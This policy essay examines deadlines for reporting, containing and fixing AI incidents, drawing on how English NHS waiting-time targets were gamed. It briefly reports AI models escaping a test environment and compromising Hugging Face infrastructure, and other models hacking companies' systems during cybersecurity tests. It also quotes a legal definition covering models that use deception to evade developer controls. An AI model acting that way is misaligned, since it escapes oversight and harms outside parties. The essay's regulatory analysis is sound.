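# Designing Deadlines for AI Incident Response That Resist Gaming

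## Deadlines for AI incidents and waiting-time targets for hospitals

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system causes harm or acts outside what its developer or user authorised. Lawmakers in the European Union and several American states have set deadlines for developers to report serious incidents, and regulators are now considering how fast a developer should have to fix, restrict or withdraw a system that misbehaves. Such a rule sets the number of hours or days allowed between an event that starts the clock, such as the discovery of the incident, and one that stops it, such as the filing of a report. The rule is easier to write than to make work, because the people responsible for meeting a deadline can do so by doing the job faster or by finding some other way to stop the clock.

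England's tax-funded National Health Service (NHS) has had that problem for more than twenty years. In the early 2000s the government set time limits for emergency departments, ambulances and planned operations, and managers who missed them risked losing their jobs. Reported waits fell sharply, partly because of gaming, which means meeting the letter of a target in ways that do not serve its purpose or that work against it.

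### Incidents, and the three acts a deadline can govern

The most prominent AI incident of 2026 happened in July, when OpenAI models escaped their test environment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, an AI startup. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) recount in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that OpenAI disclosed the event to the public and to the EU's AI Office. They think the AI Act made it reportable but may not cover future incidents. Anthropic, another developer, has reported that some of its Claude models hacked into three companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. The July escape would have been a near miss, an event that could have caused serious harm but did not, if OpenAI's staff had stopped it before it reached anyone else's servers.

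Both cases began as tests, where the law is least settled. The EU is investigating the two companies, but *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reports that it is unclear whether the AI Act covers models that escape a testing environment. In the United States, *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) reports that a company that finds alarming behaviour in testing may have no clear duty to disclose it if the behaviour has caused no data breach, investor loss or consumer harm.

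After an event like the one at Hugging Face, a developer can do three things, and a deadline can apply to any of them. It can report what happened to an authority. It can contain the problem quickly, before anyone knows the cause, by restricting the system (for instance, cutting an agent's access to the internet) or rolling back to an earlier version of the model. And it can fix the fault with a patch, which changes the software or the model's behaviour. Cutting access may take minutes, while a patch may have to wait until engineers understand why the model did what it did. A single time limit for "responding" would therefore be too long for containment or too short for repair, and probably both.

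### The reporting windows

No single American federal law governs the disclosure of dangerous AI behaviour. The nearest general rule, Merken and Scarcella explain, comes from the Securities and Exchange Commission: a public company has four business days to disclose a cybersecurity incident once it decides that the incident matters to investors. Three states have gone further. California's SB 53 and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act both apply to developers of "frontier" models, those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and Gluck, in *Comparison of California’s SB 53 and New York’s RAISE Act*, finds that they define a reportable "critical safety incident" identically. The definition has four branches:

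- access to a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), or changes to them, that nobody authorised and that lead to death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass, where "catastrophic" means at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage;
- loss of control of a model that causes death, injury or loss of property;
- a model's use of deception to evade its developer's controls, in a way that shows materially increased risk.

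That is much narrower than the everyday sense of an AI incident given above.

Illinois followed with SB 315, which the governor signed on 6 July 2026 and which sets a 72-hour deadline. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* says the clock starts when a developer learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. A timeline of the act by the software distributor Carahsoft also lists a 24-hour limit for cases with an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

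The EU has two sets of deadlines for reporting serious AI incidents. Article 73 of the AI Act, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* page, covers "high-risk" systems. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists examples, including CV-sorting software, exam scoring, credit scoring and AI in robot-assisted surgery. A separate code of practice covers general-purpose models with systemic risk, the large models behind products such as chatbots, and act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* sets out the code's time limits.

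| Rule | Who reports, and to whom | Time limit | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Frontier developers, to the state Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours for imminent risk of death or serious injury (to an appropriate authority) | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Frontier developers, to the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours; 24 hours for imminent risk (to an appropriate authority) | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
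| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developers, to the state emergency management agency and the Attorney General | 72 hours; 24 hours for imminent risk (to law enforcement or a public safety authority) | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems, to the national market surveillance authority | 15 days in general; 10 days for a death; 2 days for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | Start date of 2 August 2026 never expressly moved; practical effect before December 2027 disputed |
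| EU code of practice for general-purpose models | Providers that follow the code, to the AI Office | 2 days for critical infrastructure; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | Voluntary; the binding duty behind it, in Article 55, has applied since August 2025 and demands reports "without undue delay" |

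The Paypers, a payments-industry news site, gives the California and New York dates in *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). BillTrack50, a service that tracks legislation, gives the Illinois date.

The EU code also sets separate deadlines for a short first notice, follow-up updates and a final report. Updates are due every four weeks until the provider has resolved the incident, and the final report is due within 60 days after that. Article 73 lets a provider send an incomplete first report and complete it later, but sets no separate deadline for the completed version.

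Suppose that at noon on Monday 4 January 2027 a developer confirms that one of its models has carried out a serious cyberattack, and that the event meets every definition. The New York and Illinois reports are due by noon on Thursday 7 January, the report under the EU code on Saturday 9 January, and the Californian report on Tuesday 19 January. If the attack puts lives at imminent risk, all three American reports are due by noon on Tuesday 5 January.

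It is hard to say whether Article 73 already binds anyone. When the European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) appeared, the duty was due to start in August 2026 along with most of the Act. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, then postponed Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III because technical standards and national authorities were behind schedule. Those sections contain the rules that determine which systems are high-risk and most of the duties that apply to them. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems on the Act's list of sensitive uses, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to systems in regulated products, such as medical devices.

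Article 73 is in Chapter IX, outside those sections. The amended timetable, reproduced in Holistic AI's *Article 113*, applies the general date of 2 August 2026 to every provision it does not list, and it does not list Chapter IX. The Omnibus therefore did not expressly change the date for Article 73. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"* accordingly records the reporting duty as applicable since August 2026 to AI in one group of regulated products. *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, from Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, instead dates the same duty from December 2027 and August 2028.

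The central bank's reading makes practical sense. Article 73 binds only providers of high-risk systems, and until the classification rules apply, it is doubtful that any system legally counts as high-risk. A recital on machinery in the Omnibus gives this reading a little support, because it groups Article 73 with the high-risk requirements that are to reach machinery by August 2028. I still think the timetable's wording is stronger evidence of the date, but even if the duty is in force, it will not produce many reports while nobody is clearly subject to it. I would therefore treat Article 73 as a model text for drafting deadlines, since it has no track record yet.

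Every limit in the table is a deadline for reporting. The same laws are vague about the other two acts. Article 73 requires a provider to investigate and take corrective action "without delay", and the only nearby time limit applies to the authority, which has seven days from the notification to take appropriate measures. California and New York require large developers to publish how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents, but let the developers decide how fast to respond.

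### The English targets and the star ratings

The English targets set time limits for the service itself. A hospital stopped the four-hour clock by moving a patient out of the emergency department, whereas a developer stops the 72-hour clock by filing a form. The hospital evidence is therefore most relevant to deadlines for containing and fixing AI systems, which hardly exist yet, and somewhat less relevant to existing reporting deadlines.

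*What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) gives the standard account of the NHS target regime. Tony Blair's government attached performance targets to departmental budgets in 1998, and in 2001 it created a unit that monitored key targets for the Prime Minister. The same year, the Department of Health began to publish annual star ratings. Each NHS trust, the body that runs a hospital or an ambulance service, received a single score from zero to three stars. The score was based on about 50 kinds of target, with a small set of "key targets" counting most. By the mid-2000s the system covered about 600 organisations. A poor rating brought public shaming and a higher risk of dismissal for managers, while good performers could be exempted from detailed inspection. Bevan and Hood call this system "targets and terror" and compare it, half seriously, with Soviet planning.

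Three of the time limits matter here:

- *Emergency departments.* Hospitals had to admit, transfer or discharge nearly all patients within four hours of arrival.
- *Ambulances.* Crews had to reach 75 per cent of Category A calls, the immediately life-threatening ones, within eight minutes.
- *Planned treatment.* No patient was to wait more than 12 months for a first planned admission by the end of March 2003, or more than 9 months by the end of March 2004.

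All three are threshold targets. They measure whether a case met the time limit but not by what margin, so an ambulance that arrives after nine minutes counts the same as one that arrives after forty.

The ambulance target is the most instructive because it dates from 1996, years before trusts came under pressure to meet it. In 1999–2000 some trusts still reached only 40 per cent of Category A calls in time. In 2002–03 it became a key target for the star ratings, and by the end of that year the worst trust reported nearly 70 per cent. Planned treatment can be compared across borders, since Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland ran similar health services without star ratings. At the end of March 2003 England reported virtually nobody waiting over 12 months for a planned admission, while patients waiting that long made up 10 per cent of the waiting list in Scotland, 16 per cent in Wales and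 22 per cent in Northern Ireland. Reported waits of more than four hours in emergency departments also became much rarer.

These are all reported figures, and they are not fully reliable. Inspectors from the Commission for Health Improvement, then the health service's regulator, found that a third of ambulance trusts had "corrected" response times to bring them under eight minutes. Part of the jump in 2002–03 was real and part came from these corrections, but nobody knows the proportions.

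### What a target takes for granted

According to Bevan and Hood, governing by targets rests on two assumptions, one of which is about measurement. They divide an organisation's work into the part that target-setters care about most, α, and everything else, β. Within α, some performance has good measures (α_g), some has only imperfect measures that raise false alarms or miss real failures (α_i), and some has no usable data (α_n). A government that manages by targets assumes that leaving out β and α_n does no harm, and that the measures of α_g, alone or together with those of α_i, can represent performance as a whole.

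Waiting times look like a clear case of α_g. Clinical quality fell largely into α_n, and a hospital could do well on one and badly on the other. Bevan and Hood cite a study by Rowan and colleagues that found no relationship between a hospital's stars and the quality of its adult critical care. The same categories apply fairly well to AI incidents. The date on an incident report is easy to measure, the report's usefulness is harder to measure, and it may be impossible to tell from any form whether the model would do the same thing again next month.

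The other assumption is that gaming stays rare, which depends on who is being managed. The paper sorts service providers into four types. "Saints" disclose their own failures. "Honest triers" do not volunteer bad news, but they do not manipulate the figures either. "Reactive gamers" broadly share the government's goals but game targets when they have reason and opportunity. "Rational maniacs" do not share those goals and manipulate data to hide what they are doing. Reactive gamers are the type to worry about, because the system can create them. An honest manager who sees a less honest one rewarded with stars has a reason to start gaming too.

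The paper's three classic forms of gaming come from Soviet industry. The *ratchet effect* arises when the centre bases next year's target on this year's result, so managers who could do far better hold back. A sensible factory director beat the plan by 5 per cent and never by 25. If a regulator shortened the reporting window every year to match the fastest developers, those developers would likewise have a reason to report more slowly than they could.

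The *threshold effect* is a drift towards the limit from both sides. Those who miss the target improve, and those who were comfortably inside it can let their performance slide. It often produces bunching, an excess of cases just inside the limit compared with a smooth distribution. English emergency departments showed a peak of patients leaving at around four hours, and the ambulance trusts that had altered their records showed a sharper spike at eight minutes. Bunching alone does not prove falsification, since staff who hurry as the limit approaches produce it too. The threshold effect has no remedy without drawbacks. Targets tailored to each organisation's past results weaken it but strengthen the ratchet effect, and a uniform target does the reverse.

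*Output distortion* means hitting a target at the expense of something important that the target leaves out. The most serious English example comes from a 2003 parliamentary inquiry. A major hospital met its waiting-time target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which no target covered. As a result, 25 patients lost their vision over two years, and that figure is probably too low.

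Three more specific manoeuvres recur wherever a deadline meets a queue of cases:

- *Reclassification* moves a case to a category with a longer deadline or none, without any change in the facts, as when hospitals with a limit on waits for a bed put trolleys in hallways and called them beds.
- *Premature closure* records a case as finished before anyone has solved the problem, as a developer would by closing an incident on the day a patch ships without checking that the behaviour has stopped.
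- *Triage distortion* handles cases in the order that suits the target and not in order of need, as when ambulance services gave some urgent patients lower priority than less serious cases that happened to carry the Category A label.

From the centre, none of this need be visible. If the people who set a target do not know which types of provider they are dealing with, a report that the target has been met is compatible with four quite different situations:

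1. All is well, including in the work that nobody measures.
2. The measured work is good, but unmeasured work has become unacceptably bad, as in the eye clinic.
3. The figures are accurate and look fine, but what staff did runs against the purpose of the target. Some hospitals left patients in ambulances outside the door until they were confident of seeing them within four hours.
4. The organisation missed the target and hid the miss by manipulating the data. In 2001 the National Audit Office found that nine trusts had improperly adjusted their waiting lists, affecting nearly 6,000 patient records, through anything from incorrect office routine to apparent deliberate misstatement.

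A regulator would be in the same position if a developer filed all its AI incident reports within 72 hours. The developer may be well run, or it may have pulled engineers off containment to write the reports, filed reports on time with nothing useful in them, or entered discovery dates two days later than the true ones.

No one knows how often each situation occurred in England. In the studies that Bevan and Hood gathered, between 7 and 33 per cent of organisations had gamed or misreported. But there was no systematic audit of the figures, and most cases surfaced through one-off inquiries or anecdote.

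## Deciding whether a fixed deadline will do more good than harm

A target can succeed even when people game it. A hospital can alter some of its recorded times and still treat most patients sooner than before, so anyone deciding whether to set a deadline has to ask whether the real gains outweigh the damage. The most complete evidence comes from the four-hour rule for English emergency departments, because researchers have studied its effect on deaths as well as on waits.

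In 2002, 23 per cent of emergency patients in England spent more than four hours in the department. Between April and June 2004, only 5.3 per cent did. Bevan and Hood (2006), in *Have targets improved performance in the English NHS?*, take these figures from the National Audit Office and add that patients became more satisfied, even though more people were using the service. But NHS spending was also rising in those years, so a before-and-after comparison cannot separate the effect of the target from the effect of the extra money. It also does not show whether leaving sooner made patients any healthier.

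### What the four-hour target did to patients

A better estimate was hard to make because England imposed the rule everywhere at once, leaving no hospitals for comparison, and nobody had collected systematic data on emergency waits before 2004. Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2023), in *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, avoided both problems by studying the pattern of waits while the rule was in force. Their 2019 draft gives the method in detail. They linked records of 24.7 million visits to 184 emergency departments between April 2011 and March 2013 to national records of deaths.

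The three economists point out on VoxEU that more than one patient in ten left in the last ten minutes before the four-hour limit. They fitted a smooth curve to the waits well away from four hours and used it to estimate when patients would have left without the limit. By that estimate, the target shortened the stay of affected patients by 21 minutes on average, or 8 per cent. "Affected" here means everyone who left between three hours and six hours forty minutes after arrival. The average saving was 7 minutes across all patients and 59 minutes for those whom the target moved from one side of the limit to the other.

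Deaths and admissions are harder to handle. Patients who stay longer tend to be sicker, so moving some of them forward raises the death rate among people leaving just before four hours, even if nobody's care has changed. Gruber and colleagues call this the composition effect. What they want to isolate is the distortion effect, the change in what happens to the same patient because of the target, which may be good or bad. They first work out the rate that composition alone would produce:

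expected rate = ρ × Y_before + (1 − ρ) × Y_after

Here ρ is the share of patients leaving between three and four hours who would have left then anyway. Y_before is the death rate for these patients without the target, and Y_after is the death rate for patients who would otherwise have stayed past four hours. The distortion effect is the observed death rate minus the expected one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ρ is 70 per cent, Y_before is 2.5 per cent and Y_after is 4 per cent. The expected death rate is then 2.95 per cent, and if only 2.55 per cent of patients die, the target has cut the death rate by 0.4 percentage points.

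Gruber and colleagues found that deaths within 30 days fell by 0.4 percentage points, which is 14 per cent of the expected rate. This reduction applies only to patients who left in the hour before the limit, and it shrank to about 3 per cent after a year.

Under the target, doctors also ordered about 5 per cent more tests, and a patient's chance of admission to a ward rose by 4.6 percentage points, or 12 per cent. The extra admissions brought no measurable increase in procedures or in nights spent in hospital, so doctors probably made many of them because admission ended the wait counted against the target. Spending per patient over 30 days rose by about 5 per cent. Gruber and colleagues put the cost of the policy at roughly $43,000 per year of life saved, near the top of the range British authorities usually accept.

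Either the shorter waits or the extra admissions could have saved those lives, so the economists looked for groups in which the target had changed one but not the other. Across 36 groups of diagnoses, the target cut waits most for the most serious conditions but raised admissions no more for them than for the rest, and deaths fell most where waits fell most. On days when the wards were crowded, doctors made fewer extra admissions, but waits fell about as much as usual and the reduction in deaths was no smaller. Circulatory, respiratory and digestive conditions, many of which need fast treatment, accounted for about 70 per cent of the reduction in deaths, while deaths from cancer did not change significantly. The economists concede that these three patterns don't prove that shorter waits saved the lives, but all three suggest it.

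### What the estimate assumes

The method assumes that the target changed nothing for patients who would have left well before the limit. If doctors had neglected quick cases to speed up slow ones, the estimate would miss that harm. Gruber and colleagues found no sign of this among patients expected to leave within three hours. But new arrivals who were likely to stay more than three hours did wait longer when other patients were close to the limit.

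The method also treats the patients whom staff hurried through as similar to those who stayed past four hours. The two groups were similar in age and in how often they came by ambulance. The hurried patients had a slightly worse history of illness, which would make the estimate of lives saved too low. Doctors had little room to choose whom to hurry, since a typical department had only three or four patients approaching the limit in any hour.

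A more serious weakness is that the method assumes the target did not affect the care of patients who overran, since it uses them to estimate how late patients would have fared without the target. Yet a threshold target gives staff no reason to hurry once a patient has passed four hours. If some of these patients received worse care because they had already missed the target, that would have raised their death rate and inflated the estimate of lives saved.

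The 14 per cent figure also estimates only what would happen if the government removed the incentive but hospitals kept the staff, software and routines they had built around it. The effect of the whole policy since 2004 could be larger or smaller.

Research on long waits makes it plausible that a deadline would help. Medical Xpress' *5 hour+ emergency care wait before admission linked to heightened death risk* (2022) covers a study of 5.2 million patients whom English emergency departments admitted between April 2016 and March 2018. The researchers compared deaths within 30 days with the number expected given the patients' age, sex, deprivation and other illnesses, and the crowding in the department. Death rates began to rise five hours after arrival and kept rising until twelve hours, where reliable data ended. There was one extra death for every 82 patients who waited six to eight hours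 for a ward bed. The researchers had no measure of how acutely ill each patient was on arrival, so some of the excess may reflect sicker people taking longer to treat. The study also examined delays rather than targets, so it supports a limit near four hours only if the limit actually shortens waits.

### Softer targets in the rest of the United Kingdom

Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland had waiting-time targets too, but they attached weaker consequences to them. From 2001 England lowered its maximum permitted wait for planned operations in steps from 18 months towards 6, and enforced it through the star ratings. Scotland kept a 12-month guarantee until 2003, monitored results loosely and did not publish them by hospital. *Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care* (Propper, Sutton and colleagues, 2008) compared the change in waits in England with the change in Scotland, and estimated that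 the English regime cut the average wait by 13 days and the longest waits by much more.

The researchers also looked for the damage critics had predicted. Hospitals did not treat fewer emergency patients or appear to reorder their waiting lists to suit the target. The quality of care, as far as the researchers could measure it, held steady or improved. Hospitals had suspended or removed some patients from waiting lists, which took those patients out of the count, but the researchers concluded that this had not harmed anyone's health.

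All four UK countries adopted the same target of reaching life-threatening ambulance calls within eight minutes. Bevan and Hamblin (2009), in *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls*, report that only England met it. Wales was supposed to meet it by the end of 2001, but in 2004 its ambulances were still reaching only about half of these calls in time. The Welsh government responded by lowering the required share from 75 per cent to 65 and then to 60. Part of England's lead was false, because many English trusts had "corrected" their times. Health spending is a poor explanation for the rest, because England spent less per head than the other three countries.

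Bevan and Hamblin attribute the difference to England's public ranking of its services, which damaged the reputations of those that failed. A target evidently has little effect when missing it has no consequences.

### Australia and New Zealand

Other countries copied the English emergency target, which reduced crowding but had unclear effects on health. Western Australia introduced a four-hour rule in 2009. Ngo, Forero and colleagues (2018), in *Impact of the Four-Hour Rule in Western Australian hospitals*, compared trends before and after the rule, using 3.2 million visits to five hospitals from 2002 to 2013. The share of admitted patients who had spent more than eight hours in the emergency department had been rising, and this trend improved sharply at all five hospitals. Length of stay improved at four hospitals and got worse at one. Australia adopted a national target soon afterwards.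 According to *Intensive care unit admission from the emergency department*, the national target seems to have shortened stays, but its effect on deaths in hospital is controversial and appears to vary by jurisdiction.

New Zealand set a six-hour limit on emergency department stays for 95 per cent of patients and enforced it through phone calls from officials instead of formal penalties. Tenbensel, Chalmers and colleagues (2017), in *New Zealand's emergency department target*, calculated the length of stay at four hospitals in two ways. The total figure included time in short-stay units, where patients could remain under observation after leaving the emergency department, and the reported figure left it out. Reported stays kept falling until 2012, but total stays fell only between 2008 and 2010. For the first year or so, hospitals had improved the flow of patients, and staff described the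 changes in interviews. After that, much of the apparent progress came from moving patients to short-stay units, where their time was not counted.

Tenbensel and colleagues cite a similar result from England. At 15 hospitals, compliance with the four-hour target kept improving between 2004 and 2006, but the median stay did not. The median stay for patients who needed a ward bed grew longer every year.

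### The case against, and the reply

Critics of the four-hour target mainly object that it distorts medical decisions and that the number is arbitrary, since nothing changes in a patient's body between minute 239 and minute 240. A medical student quoted by Gruber and colleagues said staff knew patients by their waiting time rather than by name or condition. The review *Innovations to reduce demand and crowding in emergency care* adds that the target measures a process and does little to improve quality, that it creates conflict between emergency staff and the rest of the hospital, and that junior doctors lose training when they pass complex work to other departments to save time.

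The distortion is real, and the placeholder admissions are good evidence of it. But on the best available estimate, the lives saved outweighed that harm.

The limit can be somewhat arbitrary, because any number near the point where harm begins would work. Doctors often cannot tell on arrival which headache is a stroke. A limit that hurries everyone wastes effort on patients who could have waited, but it also speeds up care for those whose urgency nobody had recognised, and Gruber and colleagues think this is how the target saved lives. A commentator quoted by Medical Xpress accepts that better measures might exist, but would keep four hours, or a limit very close to it, until somebody produces a measure that patients trust.

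This reply works only where most of the hurry is useful. By 2005, English family doctors also had to meet a target of offering every patient an appointment within two working days. Many practices complied by refusing to book anyone further ahead, and in one survey 30 per cent of patients said they could not book three or more working days in advance. Many of those patients wanted a convenient day the following week and could have waited for it without harm. Bevan and Hood report that Tony Blair seemed surprised when a voter complained about this on television during the election campaign.

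### When a deadline helps

The difference between the stroke patient and the person who wanted an appointment next week suggests that a deadline is useful only when delay itself does harm. New Zealand's short-stay units suggest that an outsider must also be able to see whether the required act has happened, and that the visible act must be close to the one that matters. The party bound by the deadline must also be able to perform the act, because staff who cannot do what a rule demands will look for something else that satisfies it. Emergency departments often could not perform it because, as *Games People Play* points out, a patient's stay may depend on beds, specialists and scanners that other parts of the hospital control.

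The three things a developer can do after an AI incident meet these conditions to very different degrees.

| Act | Does delay do harm? | Can an outsider see that it has happened? | Can the developer do it on demand? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting | Yes, if the recipient can warn others or step in | The filing, yes; its accuracy, only with access to the evidence | Yes, for a short notice of the known facts |
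| Restriction or rollback | Yes, for as long as the system can repeat the harm | Largely, if the public or the regulator can test the system | Usually, if the developer hosts the model; not for copies that others have downloaded |
| Fixing the fault | Less, once the developer has contained the system | A patch is visible, but its success is hard to confirm | Not while the cause is unknown |

A fixed deadline is most justified for restricting an AI system or rolling it back, but current laws set no deadline for either. An AI agent that has broken into another company's servers keeps doing damage until someone cuts its access. The main drawback of restriction or rollback is that it disrupts customers who depend on the system, so the deadline should apply only to serious cases.

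A fixed deadline makes sense for reporting because a late report can harm people, but only if an early one would have let somebody act, for instance by telling the owner of the servers to change its passwords. If the authority files the notice and does nothing, a 72-hour limit adds paperwork without reducing harm. This is a reason to require a brief first notice to someone able to respond, and to allow more time for a full analysis.

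Fixing the fault is the step least suited to a fixed deadline. Under a 30-day limit, a developer that still did not know the cause on day 29 would have an incentive to close the incident prematurely. A regulator could more sensibly set dates for progress reports and keep the system restricted until the developer can show that the repair works.

### Where the comparison with hospitals fails

AI incidents are few and unlike one another, whereas an English emergency department sees hundreds of patients a day, many with similar conditions. Gruber and colleagues needed millions of visits to detect a change of 0.4 percentage points in deaths, and nobody could detect such a change from a few dozen incident reports. A regulator will therefore have to argue from the nature of the harm that delay is dangerous, while a health minister can cite one death per 82 delayed patients. Requiring a company to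 meet the deadline in, say, 95 per cent of cases also makes no sense if it has three serious incidents a year. The deadline has to apply to each incident, with some provision for unforeseen cases.

The developer also holds nearly all the evidence. A hospital receptionist records when a patient arrives, and the patient knows the time too. When a model misbehaves, the logs showing what it did and when staff noticed are usually on the developer's computers. The people harmed may not know that anything happened. For example, a job applicant rejected by a faulty CV-sorting system sees only the rejection. English patients could complain to newspapers, members of parliament and, on one occasion, the Prime Minister. Fewer people can tell when an AI developer misses a deadline, so the same rule would probably be easier to game.

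In one respect, fixed deadlines suit AI incident response better than hospitals. A developer can often switch off a feature in minutes, but a hospital with full wards cannot create beds in four hours. A deadline can achieve more when people are able to act but reluctant than when they lack the capacity.

### A fixed limit or "without undue delay"

Lawmakers can also use a standard such as "without undue delay" instead of a fixed deadline, as the EU did in Article 55 of the AI Act. This suits incidents that differ widely. Two weeks might be reasonable for a subtle bias in exam scoring, while two hours might be too long for an agent running uncontrolled on someone else's network. The standard also avoids giving developers a fixed limit they can gradually come to use in full. With a 72-hour limit, they may start to treat a response at hour 71 as prompt.

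A rule against undue delay is hard to enforce. To show that a delay was undue, a regulator must establish what a careful developer would have done, using evidence that the developer holds. Only guidance and decided cases can settle what "undue" means, and with so few incidents, those cases will accumulate slowly. With a fixed deadline, engineers know before an incident how long they will have, and a regulator can prove a breach from two timestamps, provided that neither has been falsified.

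None of the hospital studies compares a fixed limit with an open standard, so they do not settle the choice between the two. The ambulance services of England and Wales had the same fixed limit and differed only in what happened to services that missed it. Scotland came closest to an open standard in 2000, when its government announced an "expectation" that nobody would wait more than nine months for a planned admission by the end of 2003. But this was still a numerical limit, and Propper and colleagues note that officials did not monitor it strongly.

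A fixed deadline and an open standard work better together than apart. A rule could require a first notice without undue delay and in any event within 72 hours. A developer that needlessly held back notice of an urgent case until hour 71 would then be in breach. The same wording would suit restriction and rollback, with a much shorter time limit. For repairs, where no realistic time limit can be set in advance, the rule would have to use the open standard without a deadline for completion, but it could set fixed dates on which the developer must explain what it has done so far.

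## Choosing the event that starts the clock

A developer that can choose when its 72 hours begin can take as long as it likes to report. English hospitals had some control over when two of their clocks started, so official figures left out a lot of waiting.

### Waits that hospitals kept out of the count

The four-hour clock started when a patient arrived in the emergency department, so some hospitals kept patients in ambulances outside. The BBC's *Does the four-hour A&E target matter?* lists this as one of the two most common ways to game the target. Ambulances waiting outside could not answer other calls, and Bevan and Hood cite a case in which someone died.

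Under the written rules, keeping patients in ambulances could delay the start of the clock by at most 15 minutes. A health minister told Parliament in December 2002 that a patient still in the ambulance after 15 minutes counted as having arrived (Hansard, 2002). NHS England and NHS Improvement's *A&E Attendances and Emergency Admissions Monthly Return Definitions* (2019) keeps this rule, starting the clock at handover or 15 minutes after the ambulance arrives, whichever is earlier. A patient who spent an hour outside would therefore enter with 3 hours and 15 minutes of the four-hour limit left.

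Long queues still formed. The blog Healthcare Economist repeats a *Daily Mail* count of 43,576 patients who waited more than an hour to be let in, which the Department of Health said was about 1 per cent of emergency journeys. Some hospitals may have ignored the 15-minute rule, but some may also have had no room, and the count doesn't distinguish between these explanations. If lack of room was the main cause, the rule kept the waits in the statistics but didn't get patients indoors sooner.

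Hospitals had much more control over a second clock, which timed how long patients waited for a bed. The wait was not supposed to exceed 12 hours, and England counted it from the decision to admit. Under the official definition, the wait begins when a clinician "decides and records" that the patient will be admitted, or when any treatment that has to happen in the emergency department is complete, if that is later. A doctor can therefore delay the start of the clock by delaying the decision. policyskeptic (2018), an analyst's blog, alleges that many hospitals did not make the decision until they knew a bed was free.

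The Royal College of Emergency Medicine, the professional body for emergency doctors, used freedom of information requests to compare waits counted from the decision to admit with waits counted from arrival. Its *Tip of the Iceberg 12 Hour Stays in the Emergency Department* (2022) found that 74 hospital trusts reported 25,563 waits of 12 hours or more in 2021 on the official measure, which starts at the decision to admit. The same trusts had 381,991 when the wait was counted from arrival. Ten of them reported no 12-hour waits on the official measure, although 31,800 of their patients had spent at least that long in the department.

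Manipulation cannot explain the whole gap. Some patients need hours of tests before anyone can decide whether to admit them, and the larger figure includes people who went home after a very long stay. The ratio also varies too much for a fixed multiplier to correct the official figure. Across England it was 21 to 1 in 2020–21 but 4.8 to 1 in 2022, with 1,656,206 waits counted from arrival and 347,703 from the decision to admit, according to RCEM (2023).

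Unlike England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland start the 12-hour clock at arrival, according to PoliticsHome. The difference misled the Prime Minister, who compared the English and Welsh figures in Parliament as if they measured the same thing and drew criticism from the chair of the UK Statistics Authority. NHS England had collected waits from arrival for years, but HSJ (2023) reports that it began publishing them only after emergency doctors campaigned for it. The first release showed 125,505 patients with 12-hour waits from arrival, more than double the highest figure ever recorded on the old measure.

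### Who controls each legal trigger

A developer's finding that an incident has occurred is much like a doctor's decision to admit a patient. In both cases, the party bound by the deadline makes and records the judgement, and can delay it. Legislators could start the clock at several other events, which differ mainly in how much control they leave to the developer.

| Clock starts at | Used in | Who controls the timing | Main weakness |
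|---|---|---|---|
| Occurrence | Neither the EU's Article 73 nor the three state laws | Nobody, if the event is sudden | The time can run out before anyone knows |
| Detection, such as an automatic alert | Neither Article 73 nor the three state laws | The developer, through what it monitors | Rewards weak monitoring; alerts are often false |
| Awareness | Article 73, for its outer limits | Whoever is looking for incidents | Unclear whose awareness counts |
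| Reasonable belief | New York and Illinois | Mostly the facts, once they reach the developer | Disputes over which facts were enough |
| Discovery | California | The developer | Can mean finding the event or recognising that it is reportable |
| Established or likely causal link | Article 73, for its duty to report immediately | The investigator, usually the developer | A thorough investigation can go on for weeks |
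| Materiality | US securities rule on cyber incidents | The company's management | Measures importance to investors |

New York's RAISE Act gives a developer 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, counted from when it determines that one has occurred or from when it learns facts "sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that one has. Because of the second starting point, the developer gains no time by postponing its determination. If an engineer reads logs on Monday showing that an agent has taken control of a stranger's server, the clock starts on Monday, even if the committee that classifies incidents does not meet until Friday. Gluck notes that the standard can require a report before anyone has confirmed harm.

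California's SB 53 counts 15 days from "discovery". A developer could argue that it discovered the incident on Friday, when the committee recognised it as reportable. New York's wording leaves much less room for that argument.

Article 73 of the EU's AI Act combines a late trigger with an earlier one. A provider must report immediately after it establishes a causal link between its system and the harm, or a reasonable likelihood of one. On its own, this would let a provider delay by investigating carefully, so the Article also requires a report within 15 days of the provider becoming aware of the incident, whatever the state of the investigation. If someone has died, the provider must report as soon as it suspects a link.

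The Article is less clear about whose awareness counts. The text on artificialintelligenceact.eu refers to the provider "or, where applicable, the deployer", meaning the organisation that uses the system. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025), which summarises the European Commission's draft guidance, counts the 15 days from the provider's awareness and says deployers should tell the provider within 24 hours. If a hospital takes three weeks to tell the provider of a diagnostic system that the system has contributed to a serious injury, the provider has already missed its deadline if the hospital's awareness started the clock, but still has 15 days if only its own awareness counts. A clearer rule would give the deployer its own deadline and start the provider's clock when the provider learns of the incident.

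In a large organisation, an engineer may know of an incident weeks before the legal department does, so it can be unclear whose knowledge starts the clock. A law can settle this by counting the knowledge of any employee or contractor, but some clocks will then start because a junior employee misread a log.

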